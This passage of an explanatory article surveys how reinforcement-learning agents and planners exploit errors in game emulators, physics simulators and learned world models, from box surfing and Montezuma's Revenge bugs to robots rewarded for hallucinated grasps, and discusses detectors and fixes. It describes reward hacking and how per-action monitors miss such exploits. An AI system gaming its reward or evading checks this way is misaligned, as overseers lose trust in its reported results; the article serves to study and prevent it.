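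The main result comes from only three training runs, but a progression through six stages is less likely to be luck than a single high score.

### Ramps, walls and contact physics

Other tricks in the same project did depend on errors in the physics. Hiders learned to get rid of the ramps by pushing them out of the arena. OpenAI attributed this to an abuse of contact physics in its captions, which the technology site Packt Hub repeats. Seekers learned to run at a wall with a ramp at the right angle, which launched them into the air. Tech Monitor (2019) reproduced a clip of this that OpenAI posted in September 2019.

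Neither account explains the faulty calculation. The launch resembles the jumps of Sims's creatures, which got their height from a badly handled collision, and simulated bodies are likely to overlap where a solid ramp is forced against a solid wall. If such an overlap is the cause, setting up the launch takes several ordinary steps, but the energy comes from one contact.

In a third, rare trick, hiders picked up a box and ran away with it forever, because at first the rewards did not discourage leaving the arena. In the published version of the game, agents lose 10 points for going too far outside a square 18 metres across.

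Programmers closed the gap that let hiders run away, as Sims and Cheney's team had patched their simulators. They didn't change the movement rule that allowed surfing, but the hiders countered it by locking the boxes. Teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time before they had locked every box.

### The key that came back

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores a series of chambers, collecting keys and diamonds and avoiding traps. Random play earns points only about once in half a million steps. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, therefore trained an agent using a recording of one good game. They first started the agent near the end of the recording, where it needed only a few correct moves to match the demonstrator's remaining score. Whenever at least a fifth of its attempts succeeded, they moved the starting point further back,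 until the agent could play the whole game.

The trained agent scored 74,500 points, compared with 71,500 in the demonstration. A little over four minutes into the double-speed video of the agent's game, a key it could use reappeared, and it took a different route from the demonstrator's.

The project's descriptions disagree about why the key reappeared. A copy of the team's code page, *atari-reset*, says the agent exploited "a flaw in the emulator" to make it reappear. The paper calls the reappearance "a feature of the game that was unknown to us" and explains that enough time had passed for the key to return. If the emulator is at fault, this is model exploitation in the strict sense, because the real console would behave differently. If the game's designers made keys come back, the agent was using a rule of the game that the team didn't know. Playing the same moves on an original console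 would probably settle the question. The paper's explanation is more specific, so the case is a doubtful example of a simulator bug.

The training method may help explain how the agent found the key. An agent that starts from the beginning has to survive for minutes before a key can return, while one that starts late in the recording may find the key already there and a short walk away. Starting late shortens the search for the intended solution, and it would do the same for a long-delayed exploit.

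The key's value is unknown. Salimans and Chen attribute the extra 3,000 points to additional diamonds and mention the key separately. The evidence also comes from one successful training run, which took two weeks on 128 graphics processors and about 50 billion frames of play. Repeating it often enough to measure consistency would have taken too much computing, and OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration* (2018) reports that some runs failed altogether.

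### What a check on single actions would see

In most of these cases, a program that checked each action as the agent took it and flagged illegal or rare ones would have flagged nothing.

| Exploit | Actions it would inspect | Information that would expose the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Blinking platforms | Hops from cube to cube | The level is already complete |
| Trading lives | Hops, with an occasional jump off the edge | The jumps recur, always with the enemy close behind |
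| Box surfing | Moving while holding a box | The agent is standing on the box |
| Launch off a wall | Running with a ramp | The agent's speed before and after the contact |
| Returning key | Picking up a key | The agent has taken this key before |

The jump off the pyramid is the only action in the table that might look wrong by itself, and bad players also make it. A rule against the jump would stop the trade, as ending the episode at each death does, but the rule would also forbid sacrifices that can be good play in other games.

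Checking the state along with the action works better. The check could flag any agent that applies a movement force while off the floor, which would catch every surfer. It would also flag seekers jumping between a ramp and a fort, so someone would have to write exceptions. The launch off a wall is easier to catch because a sudden gain in energy shows up within a step or two.

For the blinking platforms and the key, the program would need to know both the state and what the game should do next, which the experimenters themselves did not know in either case. Chrabaszcz and colleagues found the Q\*bert bug by watching the trained policies play, and even then could not explain it.

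An unusually high score is another possible warning sign, such as a Q\*bert policy earning nearly a million points when its rivals earn 17,000 or less. But a cutoff based on those rivals' scores would soon have become useless. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) lists mean Q\*bert scores of 437,607 for a reinforcement learner called Agent57 and 238,454 for a newer one called MEME, and readers can't tell from these scores whether either agent used the bug. A low score can also mislead. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) found that in a few Atari games the emulator deducts a million points when the score reaches a million, so an agent that plays almost perfectly can appear to be a poor one.

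In hide-and-seek, the score would not have revealed box surfing. A seeker earns +1 for each step on which its team sees a hider, whether it entered the fort by a ramp or on a surfing box, and it cannot earn more than 144 points in a game by any method. Baker and colleagues also note that a team's reward need not change when it discovers a new skill, because its opponents are adapting at the same time. Surfing did appear in their statistics as a slight rise in how far the boxes moved after the preparation phase.

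## Planners that search over action sequences

The Q\*bert policies and the hide-and-seek agents came from a search done during training, whereas a planner searches at every decision. It scores candidate action sequences by their predicted rewards, carries out the beginning of the best one, observes the resulting state and plans again. Engineers call this loop model predictive control.

With a horizon of *H* steps, the planner looks for the actions that maximize

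*J* = Σ *r*(*ŝ*ₜ, *a*ₜ), summed over *t* = 0, …, *H* − 1, where *ŝ*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*ŝ*ₜ, *a*ₜ).

Here *r* is the predicted reward, *f* is the simulator or learned model, and *ŝ*₀ is the current state. The planner observes only *ŝ*₀, and *f* computes every later state from its own previous prediction. Many planners for robots and mazes use a simpler score, the distance between the last predicted state and a picture of the goal. They minimize this distance, called the cost, so a low cost corresponds to a high reward.

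### Three ways to propose sequences

The simplest planner, random shooting, draws *N* action sequences at random, scores them all and keeps the best. In the delivery-cart example, only one of the 3,125 five-step sequences exploits the simulator's error. A planner that draws 300 sequences has about a 9 percent chance of including it, and one that draws 10,000 has about a 96 percent chance. More samples don't always lead to better plans. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) analyzes a simplified case in which all the candidates are equally good in reality, so a larger pool improves the chosen plan's predicted score but not its real one.

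The cross-entropy method (CEM) uses each round of samples to direct the next. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) sets out the usual steps:

1. Draw *N* action sequences from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution.
2. Run each through the learned model and compute its cost.
3. Select the *K* sequences with the lowest cost.
4. Move the centre of the distribution to their average, set its spread to theirs, and repeat.

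After the last round, the planner uses the centre of the distribution as its plan. *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026) samples 300 sequences per round, keeps the best 10, and runs 15 rounds. It then carries out only the first action of the best sequence.

CEM can exploit model errors more effectively than random shooting because it builds on partial success. Suppose an error raises the predicted reward most when each of five actions is in the top tenth of its range. Only one random sequence in 100,000 meets that condition. But if each high action raises the predicted reward a little by itself, every round of CEM shifts all five upwards, and a few thousand samples may be enough. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) describes this as the optimizer repeatedly concentrating on sequences where the model's error is favourable.

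CEM loses this advantage when incomplete versions of an exploit earn no extra reward. In the cart example, they score no better than standing still, because the reward comes only at the last step. Even if the first round happened to include the exploit, most of the selected sequences would never accelerate the cart, so the next round would be less likely to contain it. CEM is much better suited to exploiting errors in a neural network's predictions, because those errors tend to vary smoothly with the actions.

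Gradient-based planners don't rely on lucky samples at all. A neural network is a differentiable function, so the planner can calculate how a tiny change to each action would alter the predicted cost. It then changes all the actions at once in the direction that lowers the cost fastest, and repeats. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, explain why this can go wrong. They write the predicted cost as the true cost minus the model's optimism, *C*_pred = *C*_true − ε, so that each step moves in the direction

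−∇*C*_pred = −∇*C*_true + ∇ε.

When a planner adjusts its actions to raise the predicted outcome, one part of the step improves the real outcome and the other increases the model's overestimate of it. As the plan gets close to the best possible, the first part shrinks towards zero, but nothing shrinks the second. Even a small model error can have a large effect on the step's direction if it changes steeply with the actions.

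*Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) tested how little optimization it takes to exploit a learned model's errors. It started from recorded actions and the states they had actually led to. A single gradient step away from a recorded action could produce a different action whose predicted outcome was closer to that state than the recorded action's predicted outcome.

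Gradient-based planners do not necessarily exploit a model more than sampling planners do, and the difference appears to depend on the model and the task. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared both kinds on a simulated navigation task. Every planner's plans scored lower than predicted. The gap ranged across planners from 2.05 to 2.19 points at a horizon of 10 steps, and from 2.41 to 2.56 at 30 steps. The purely gradient-based planner had the largest gap at the longer horizons, but by a small margin.

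### Playfun and the Nintendo games

A planner that searches in an exact copy of a game has no model errors to exploit, so any faults it finds are in the game itself. Murphy (2013), in *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings*, built such a planner, playfun, for Nintendo games. It ran each game in an emulator whose complete state it could save and restore.

Playfun derived its score from a short recording of a person playing. It looked for bytes in the console's memory that generally went up during play, such as the level number, the points or Mario's position, and treated further increases as progress, without needing any information about what each byte meant.

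Murphy's early attempts played poorly because they didn't look far enough ahead. His program first tried all 256 button combinations for a single frame, a sixtieth of a second, and chose the best. At best, Mario twitched in place. Choosing among ten-frame snippets of the recording worked better, but Mario still couldn't clear the pipes, because a high jump requires holding the button for 40 to 50 frames.

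The final version of Playfun kept 40 possible futures, each 50 to 800 frames long, so it looked between one and thirteen seconds ahead. The first ten frames of each future were a candidate for the next move. Playfun tested each candidate by simulating all 40 futures after it, which took about 1,600 rollouts in total. It then played the best candidate and started again. A fast desktop computer needed about an hour to produce 16 seconds of play.

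In Super Mario Bros., this search found a bug in the rule for stomping on enemies. Mario bounced off one enemy and rose into the feet of another, which would normally kill him. But his jump had peaked just before the collision, so he was moving downwards, and the game counts any contact during downward movement as a stomp, even if the enemy is above him. The second bounce carried him to a platform he could not otherwise have reached.

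This meets the test for multi-step exploits quite well. Jumping and bouncing off enemies are ordinary moves, the timing matters, and without the first bounce Mario would not have been in position for the second. Flying towards the second Goomba would have had no benefit within a planning horizon of a few frames.

Another bug in the game held playfun back. In the second level, Mario jumped onto a ledge to collect coins and then stayed there, jumping against a wall. The bug, which was already known, lets the screen scroll slightly without Mario getting anywhere, and playfun treated these small scrolls, combined with memory bytes that count time, as progress. After about six weekends, Murphy found that he had weighted the memory bytes incorrectly. Once he corrected the error, Mario took the coins and jumped back down.

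Playfun's best-known behaviour, pausing the game to avoid a bad outcome, involves no bug. In Tetris it stacked the pieces badly, paused just before the next piece would have ended the game, and never resumed. In Bubble Bobble it paused for about a thousand frames when all its futures looked bad. During the pause it kept replacing old futures with new random ones until one looked good, then resumed and killed three monsters in quick succession. Pausing worked as the games' programmers intended. The fault was in the score playfun was trying to increase, which kept rising with the music counter and never penalized waiting.

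### Saved states and the treasure room curse

Saving states lets a search find long exploits in far fewer attempts. If an exploit has three stages and random play completes each stage once in 100 attempts, a search that always starts from the beginning needs about a million attempts to complete all three in a row. A search that saves the state after each stage needs about 300, because it can start from the last completed stage and look only for the next one.

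The saving depends on recognizing which states are worth keeping, and the first two stages of an exploit may earn no points. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) therefore kept every state that looked new. The program shrank each screen of Montezuma's Revenge to a grey picture of 11 by 8 pixels and stored one emulator state for each distinct picture. It then repeatedly restored a stored state and played 100 random actions, usually repeating the previous one, and stored a state for each new picture it reached. If it reached an old picture with more points, or with equal points in fewer steps, it replaced the stored state. Restoring states cut the number of simulated steps at least tenfold compared with replaying the actions that led to them.

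The team made 100 runs of 1.2 billion frames each, and 57 of them completed the first level. In 51 of those, the highest-scoring sequence used a little-known bug called the "treasure room curse". The treasure room is the last room of a level, and the game normally moves the player on after a short time. A specific series of actions prevents this, so the player can stay and indefinitely collect the 1,000-point gems that keep appearing.

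Before training a policy on the best sequences, Ecoffet and colleagues removed the ones that used the bug by discarding every sequence that had not reached the highest level found in that run. This works because a player who triggers the bug cannot leave the treasure room. The filter would miss a bug that gives points and still lets the player reach later levels.

In a different version, the program received the character's position, room, level and keys instead of a coarse picture, and was much more likely to explore from the furthest level it had reached. None of its highest-scoring sequences used the bug. The best run completed 1,441 levels and scored over 18 million points. The bug was still in the game, but presumably the search could score more by advancing to new levels than by staying to use it.

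The search can work without saved states. *First return, then explore* describes a variant that trains a policy to return to a promising place. This variant takes more steps because the agent has to play its way back each time, but it averaged 97,728 points in Montezuma's Revenge.

A more recent search found a previously undocumented bug in the same game. Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, ran 128 copies of the game at once, each making random moves for a few steps at a time. Whenever a copy lost a life, the program replaced it with a clone of the copy with the most points in its group, breaking ties in favor of the least familiar screen. When the team removed the preference for unfamiliar screens, the search no longer completed even the first level, so saved states alone were evidently not enough.

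The bug is in a room with a rope and a rolling skull. If the character jumps left off the rope and hits the skull's platform while carrying a key, the game removes the key and awards points. The key in the first room reappears after a while, so the character can fetch it and repeat the jump without limit. Picking up a key and jumping off a rope are both routine in this game. The jump earns no reward without the key, so the sequence passes the test for a multi-step exploit.

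Cloning makes such a loop especially harmful to the search. Each repetition gives one copy more points than the others, so the program clones it, and soon most copies are repeating the trick. Mhammedi and Cohan used two checks, both of which work only for a bug that someone has already seen. To stop the loop, they wrote a detector that ran whenever the character earned points. It compared part of the screen with stored pictures of that room and checked the last four frames for a jump off the rope. If both matched, the program treated the copy as dead. To keep the treasure room curse out of their final scores, they discarded any game with 30 or more consecutive rewards of exactly 1,000 points.

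They also describe the returning key, which appeared in the earlier experiment by Salimans and Chen, as a feature of the game, because some levels require the first room's key several times. This removes most of the doubt about the key in that experiment. Some of their best policies wait near the first room for the key to reappear instead of travelling to distant rooms.

### Searching for bugs on purpose

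A search that finds bugs by accident can also be used to look for them. Ecoffet and colleagues call this commercially valuable, since a company could fix the bugs before it ships a game or simulator. Successful runs needed 640 million frames on average to complete the first level, which is about four months of play at normal speed but took 10.8 hours on one machine with 22 processor cores. At least 51 of the 100 runs went on to trigger the treasure room curse within their 1.2 billion frames. At that rate, five runs would have about a 97 percent chance of triggering it at least once.

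These numbers come from a bug that multiplies the score, which is the easiest kind for such a search to reveal. A bug that crashes the game or lets a player walk through a wall might go unnoticed among the stored states. The tester still needs a rule that separates faults from good play, such as one that warns when points keep rising while the level stays the same.

Saved states also help with diagnosis. An emulator without random events gives the same result whenever it runs the same inputs from the same state, so the programmer can replay the inputs that led to a fault. The programmer could also test which steps an exploit needs, information that is missing from most of the anecdotes about evolved creatures. Playfun regularly went back several hundred frames, blanked out some button presses or cut out whole stretches, and checked whether the result improved. Murphy used this to make the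 play better, but the same procedure would show whether an exploit still works without a particular jump.

### When a longer search makes the plan worse

A planner that uses a learned model can also exploit the model's false predictions. Ibarz and colleagues report that this problem made earlier robots that planned with learned video prediction perform inconsistently. More recent experiments measured the effect of continuing the search.

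Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, ran CEM on publicly released world models. One task, called Wall, is to move through a door between two rooms. The model predicts features of the next image for each block of five actions, and a plan consists of five blocks. In each round, CEM drew 300 plans and kept the best 30. After every round, the researchers ran the current plan in the task's simulator, which the planner could not consult, to find the true outcome.

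| Rounds of CEM on Wall | Share of 148 problems solved |
|---|---|
| 11 | 56% |
| 30 | 39% |
| 60 | 28% |

The predicted cost kept falling, while the real cost fell at first and then rose. In one example, the plan after 10 rounds reached the goal. After 30 rounds the model still predicted success, but the plan ended on the wrong side of the wall. The search found a working plan within the first 30 rounds for 122 problems, but in 64 of them it later replaced that plan with one that failed. Whenever Tian and colleagues could compare the two plans, the failing one had the lower predicted cost.

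On Wall, some of the failing plans contained unusually large actions. Restricting every action to the range in the training data reduced the share of lost solutions from 52 to 37 percent. The failures on Cube, a task in which a robot arm moves a cube, are closer to a multi-step exploit. Only 3 percent of the actions were out of range, and the same restriction left the share of lost solutions at 16 percent. The plans that still failed consisted of ordinary actions in a combination that the model mispredicted. Tian and colleagues did not remove individual actions from these plans, so it is unclear how many actions each failure required.

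The effect is common but not universal. Across 13 combinations of model, task and planner, seven lost between 14 and 68 percent of the problems they had solved. The other six lost at most 8 percent, and two lost none. The errors on Wall come from training data in which some position labels disagree with the images. After the team retrained the model on corrected labels, the planner solved 82 percent.

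They also found a repair that leaves the model unchanged. A small network estimates the sum of the five actions between two successive predicted states from those states. If the planned actions add up to something else, the planner adds a penalty to the cost. With this penalty, CEM solved 76 percent of the Wall problems after 30 rounds. The ordinary search would have solved only 56 percent even if stopped at its best round, so the penalty does more than prevent the search from running too long.

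Liu and colleagues saw a milder form of model exploitation with a gradient-based planner that steered a simulated four-legged robot through a maze. They restored the simulator to 720 saved states and measured how far from its target the robot actually ended up. Ten gradient steps reduced this error from 25.3 to 23.0. After 30 steps it was 22.8, and after 90 it was 23.4. The error predicted by the model kept falling throughout, and the gap between predicted and real error grew from 8.6 to 16.7.

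Longer optimization also seems to make the model's scores less reliable for the resulting plans. When Liu and colleagues gave the model eight recorded action sequences, it picked the best one 27 percent of the time, against 12.5 percent for a random guess. The same model picked the best of eight plans from the gradient search only 12 percent of the time. The search had selected plans whose scores no longer reflected their quality.

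### What replanning can and cannot correct

Replanning limits the effect of model errors because a false prediction lasts only until the next observation. If the model predicts that a robot will pass through a wall, the next camera image shows the robot still in front of the wall, and the new plan starts from there. The planner never carries out the later part of the old plan, where errors have had the most steps to accumulate.

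Replanning helped modestly on Cube, raising the share of problems CEM solved from 64 percent with a single search to 70 percent. Adding the check on summed actions raised this to 81 percent, so replanning alone had left many preventable failures.

Although the maze robot replanned every ten steps, or every five at the shortest horizon, three runs with the same model solved only 68, 80 and 68 percent of 50 tasks. Model exploitation may explain some of these failures. On tasks whose outcome varied between runs, failed runs placed 2.3 percent of their highest-level subgoals inside walls, compared with 0.9 percent in successful runs. But 46 of the 50 tasks were solved in at least one run, so the model could support more successes than a typical run achieved.

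*Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) offers a way to separate model error from search error. It defines model error as the lowest failure rate that any planner could reach with the same model and computing budget, and counts the remaining failures as search error. A failure caused by exploiting a flaw in the model can therefore count as search error, provided another planner would have avoided it.

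Replanning also cannot undo what has already happened. If a robot drops a cube out of reach, the next image shows the mistake, but no new plan will bring the cube back. This can happen more often when the planner carries out more actions between observations.

Even harmless mistakes can recur, because a new observation corrects the state but not the model. Suppose the delivery cart carries out the first four steps of its exploit and then checks its state. The simulator predicted that the cart would be moving again, but the cart is standing still with 3 units less charge. The planner starts a new search from there, and the simulator again predicts a gain of 4 units for the same five steps. The cart can repeat this until its battery is empty.

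To break the loop, the planner has to use the failed prediction to change the model. *OPINE-World* (2026) describes a system that does this for unfamiliar games. It represents each game as a program, searches that program for a plan that reaches a reward, and compares every prediction with what the game does. At the first mismatch, it abandons the plan, briefly collects similar cases and repairs the program. The search for high predicted reward then tests the model, since it leads to errors that affect the task. The planner still has to act on each error once before it can correct it, which matters much less in a game than on a robot.

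## Policies trained inside a learned model

A policy trained entirely inside a learned model gets no correction from real observations until training is over, whereas a planner that replans is corrected each time it observes the real state. Any ways the policy has learned to exploit the model's predictions stay in its parameters when it moves to the real environment.

### Learning to dodge in an imagined Doom

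The best-known demonstration uses Take Cover, a scenario from the shooting game Doom. Monsters on the far side of a room throw fireballs, and the player can only move left, move right or stand still. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). The scenario counts as solved if the player survives more than 750 steps on average over 100 games.

Ha and Schmidhuber describe the experiment in *World Models* and more briefly in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018). It had five steps:

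1. A random policy played 10,000 games, which the program recorded.
2. An image encoder with about 4.4 million parameters learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers.
3. A recurrent network with about 1.7 million parameters learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player was about to die.
4. An evolutionary search adjusted a controller with 1,088 parameters so that it survived as long as possible inside these predictions.
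5. The finished controller played the real game.

Here the recurrent network carries a memory of 1,024 numbers, called its hidden state, from one step to the next. The controller multiplies each of these numbers and each of the 64 image numbers by a separate weight, and the sum of the results determines the move. In each generation, 64 controllers played 16 imagined games each, and the search scored each controller by its average survival time.

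The best controller survived 918 steps on average in the model and 1,092 in the real game, where it had never trained. The leading entry on a public scoreboard scored 820. The approach worked, but only with a setting that made the model harder to exploit.

### Movements that put out fireballs

In the first experiments, the controller found ways of moving that exploited the learned model and would not work in the real game. In some imagined games, its movements kept the monsters from firing a single shot. When a fireball did start to form, the controller moved in a way that made the fireball vanish.

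The recurrent network has learned which images tend to follow which, but it has no rule that a fireball must continue to exist. A fireball lasts only as long as the numbers in the network's memory lead to a prediction that contains one. Every action changes those numbers, and certain sequences of movements probably brought the memory to a state from which the network predicted an empty room.

The controller's access to the memory made such sequences easier to find. A human player sees only the screen, but the controller also reads the numbers from which the network computes the next frame. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to seeing all the internal states of a game engine. The search can find a controller that responds to the memory pattern preceding a shot with a movement that disrupts the pattern. In the real game, the controller still reads the recurrent network's memory, but the monsters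 no longer depend on it, so a movement that clears a fireball from the memory doesn't remove the real fireball.

This is probably a multi-step exploit, because the random games contain plenty of every possible move and the payoff seems to depend on how successive moves change the memory. Nobody reports having tested this by replaying the sequence with one movement left out. *World Models* attributes such failures to states far from the training data. That explanation fits, since a player who moves at random rarely keeps up a purposeful pattern for long, and the recordings can therefore cover most long sequences badly.

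### Two faults in one table

The recurrent network predicts a mixture of alternatives for what comes next, with a probability for each, and the program draws one at random. A setting called the temperature controls the draw. At a low temperature the program nearly always takes the likeliest alternative, and at a high one it takes unlikely alternatives more often. Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and tested them in 100 real games each. The table shows mean survival times and their spreads:

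| Temperature | In the model | In the game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random policy | – | 210 ± 108 |

The gap in the top row is enormous because the imagined monsters never fire at 0.10, whatever the controller does, and not because the controller found a clever sequence of actions. At any given step a shot is presumably less likely than no shot, so a program that always picks the most likely outcome never produces one. Almost every controller then survives to the limit, which leaves the search almost nothing to select on. The resulting controller does about as well in the real game as random play. The difference between 193 and 210 could be chance if both are averages over 100 games.

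*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines a model as exploitable if it ranks one policy strictly above another while the real environment ranks them the other way round. At a temperature of 0.10, the model ranks nearly all policies equal, so it is broken rather than exploitable. Putting out fireballs fits the definition as long as it scores higher than dodging them in the model and lower in the game.

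The other rows are harder to interpret. The scores at temperature 0.50 look the same as at 0.10, but neither paper reports whether the monsters fire there. At 1.00, the controller survived 277 fewer steps in the game than in the model, which could be due to exploitation or to a model that is slightly too easy. At 1.15, the model was harder than the game, and the extra randomness made tricks that need precise control of the memory less reliable. Neither paper gives the temperature at which the controller learned to put out fireballs, so we can't treat any row as a measurement of that exploit.

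### From imagined fireballs to imagined grasps

By 2026 several groups were training robots this way, with much larger models. Their policies are vision-language-action models, neural networks that take camera images and an instruction such as "put the bread in the toaster" and produce motor commands. Such a policy first learns by imitating demonstrations, and can then be improved by reinforcement learning inside a video model. In a typical set-up, the policy outputs eight actions, the video model generates the eight frames that should follow, and the policy chooses its next actions based on the last frame. A separate network, the reward model, classifies the generated frames as success or failure.

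An early prediction error can make a failed attempt look like a success. Suppose the gripper closes slightly to one side of a banana, where a real gripper would miss it. If the video model draws the banana between the fingers, it generates the next frames from that picture, and the banana rises with the hand and lands on the plate. Each later frame may be a reasonable continuation of the one before. The reward model then correctly classifies the last frame as showing a success, and the policy is rewarded for a grasp that would have missed. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WoVR*, call this kind of mismatch *hallucination*.

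The false reward depends on several ordinary actions. The robot receives it only after it misses the grasp and then carries the imaginary banana to the plate.

Training then reinforces the mistake. Most of these systems use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several rollouts of the same task. The advantage of rollout *i*, which determines how strongly its actions are encouraged or discouraged, is

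*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

If one of eight rollouts ends in a false success and the other seven fail, the rewards are one 1 and seven 0s, with a mean of 0.125 and a standard deviation of 0.354. The false success gets an advantage of +2.47, and each failure gets −0.35. The update makes every action in the successful rollout more likely, including the missed grasp. Running into a model error once by chance is therefore enough for the update to reinforce it, and the policy needs no information about where the model is wrong. Harder tasks are more vulnerable to this because they produce few real successes to compete with a false one.

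### False successes without a policy that seeks them

Some video models predict success even for actions that fail. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) altered successful demonstrations, for instance by opening the gripper too early. They ran every altered sequence to check whether it still worked, then gave the sequences to published robot models. On one set of simulated tasks, a model rated 79 percent of 484 confirmed failures above the threshold for success. Given one success and one failure, it rated the success higher 49.7 percent of the time, no better than chance.

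No policy had trained against this model, and the altered actions were not chosen to exploit its errors, so the result shows only that the model is poor. Exploitation requires errors that favour some actions over others. In such a model, good and bad actions earn about the same reward, so reinforcement learning would face much the same problem as evolution did in Doom at temperature 0.10.

*VLAW* (2026) attributes this over-optimism to training data that consists mostly of successful demonstrations, which is a plausible cause. In one example from *MiraBench* (2026), the text prompt specified that the robot fails to lift a milk carton, but the generated video showed a clean lift.

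Making the model more pessimistic doesn't necessarily help. On a set of longer tasks, the model that Xu and colleagues tested predicted success for only 2.5 percent of failures, but it also classified 99.7 percent of successes as failures. Further training on the altered demonstrations worked better. In the main run on the first set of tasks, the share of failures that the model predicted would succeed fell to 30 percent, and it rated a success above a failure 74 percent of the time. However, the share of real successes it misjudged rose from 31 to 38 percent. In a matched comparison, more ordinary failures, collected by running a policy, improved the model much less. The altered demonstrations probably helped because they show different outcomes from the same starting point.

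The reward model adds errors of its own. *GroundedDream* (2026) tests a reward model on videos made by a simulator instead of the video model, so the true outcomes are known. The reward model estimated a success rate of 58.4 percent when the true rate was 55.2 percent. The published counts imply that it classified about 24 of 224 failures, or one in nine, as successes. *Rollback* (2026), which trains a policy on comparisons between imagined continuations, warns that a false positive turns a failed continuation into a positive training example.

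### WoVR: starting close to the critical moment

In February 2026, Jiang and colleagues released WoVR, a method for training robot policies in a video model that they assume will hallucinate. The model has about 5 billion parameters. It generates each group of frames from the most recent frames and the first frame of the episode, which keeps the scene from drifting, but errors still build up. On held-out recordings, a standard measure of the visible difference between predicted and real frames rose from 0.047 over 128 frames to 0.091 over 512. These errors accumulated without a policy steering towards them, because the model was following recorded actions.

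When a rollout begins at the start of an episode, the learned model has to generate the entire approach to an object before the grasp. WoVR therefore starts some rollouts from real recorded frames just before the point where the current policy tends to fail. It sets this point once for each task. The first generated frames then contain the decisive contact, so errors in earlier generated frames can't distort it. In the paper's illustration, a rollout from the start of the episode ends in a false success, while one that starts near the critical moment correctly ends in failure.

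The second main safeguard is to update the video model. After a first stage of training, the improved policy collects new recordings in the real environment, and the team trains the model further on them before resuming the policy's training.

The main tests use LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks for robot arms, divided into four suites of ten. LIBERO's hand-written simulator stands in for the real environment. The starting policy, OpenVLA-OFT, had been trained to imitate one demonstration per task. Every method could use 2,500 recorded attempts per suite. One baseline applied GRPO directly in LIBERO, and another, WMPO, trained a video model once and then trained the policy only inside it.

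| Success rate in LIBERO (%) | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 63.6 | 36.4 | 48.2 | 13.8 | 40.5 |
| GRPO directly in LIBERO | 66.6 | 45.2 | 52.2 | 14.6 | 44.6 |
| WMPO | 67.8 | 65.4 | 56.6 | 13.8 | 50.9 |
| WoVR | 84.2 | 80.8 | 77.4 | 35.8 | 69.5 |

Starting from a stronger policy, which had imitated all the demonstrations and succeeded 88.1 percent of the time, WoVR reached 96.0 percent and WMPO reached 92.4 percent. Both methods also improved results on physical robots. On a Franka arm that had to pick up a banana, put bread in a toaster and open a drawer, successes in 90 trials rose from 46 to 72 with WoVR and to 58 with WMPO. On a less precise arm with different tasks, successes rose from 14 to 26 with WoVR and to 17 with WMPO.

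Imagined practice therefore helped on balance, even with WMPO's fixed model. False successes can waste much of the training without making the policy worse than it was. WMPO gained nothing on the Long suite, which suggests that false successes may waste nearly all of the training when a task takes many steps.

### Is the policy looking for errors?

WoVR's training curves come closest to showing a policy that seeks out model errors. Before WoVR updated its video model, the policy's success rate inside the model could keep rising while its success rate in LIBERO lagged behind. The gap narrowed after the update. Tian and colleagues saw a similar gap when a planner searched for too long, but in WoVR it developed during training.

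An ablation supports the explanation that the policy had moved away from the model's training data. The figures are averages over the Spatial and Object suites:

| Training of the video model | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| 1,500 attempts by the starting policy | 75.8 |
| 2,500 attempts by the starting policy | 77.5 |
| 1,500 by the starting policy, then 1,000 by the improved policy | 82.5 |
| The same 2,500, but all rollouts start at the beginning | 79.7 |

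Replacing 1,000 old attempts with new ones, while keeping the total at 2,500, added 5 points. Starting near the critical moment added about 3 points.

But a policy can leave the training data even if training does not select for the model's errors. A robot that learns to grasp better also reaches new situations, and an optimistic model will overrate it there. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a fixed simulator fails most often on states that a changed policy visits. To separate the two explanations, one could train a second policy to the same level of skill in LIBERO itself and run both policies through the original video model. If the model overrates the policy trained inside it more than the one trained in LIBERO, training has selected for the model's errors. Jiang and colleagues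 do not report such a comparison, so their curves are suggestive but not conclusive.

In *Trusting Imagined Futures*, Kong, Xu and colleagues (2026) use predicted rewards to choose examples for further training and find that a high predicted reward can favour badly executed movements. They add an auditor that learns typical patterns of overestimation from pairs of imagined videos and real executions, and rejects suspicious examples. With the reward model unchanged, the auditor added 1.47 points to the success rate in LIBERO. This small gain is what one would expect if choosing by predicted reward lets some errors through.

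### HaWMPO: paying less for doubtful successes

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, leave the video model as it is and change the reward. Their method, from September 2026, adds a network that estimates how unreliable each group of eight generated frames is. To train it, they ran recorded actions through the video model and compared the result with the real recordings, using measures of visual similarity, depth and motion, together with a score for image quality. The network learned to predict the combined score without the real recording, which isn't available during imagined practice. The policy then receives

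*R̂* = (1 − α*H*) *R*,

where *R* is the original reward, *H* is the estimated hallucination between 0 and 1, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With α = 0.3, the main setting, a success with *H* = 0.5 earns 0.85 instead of 1.

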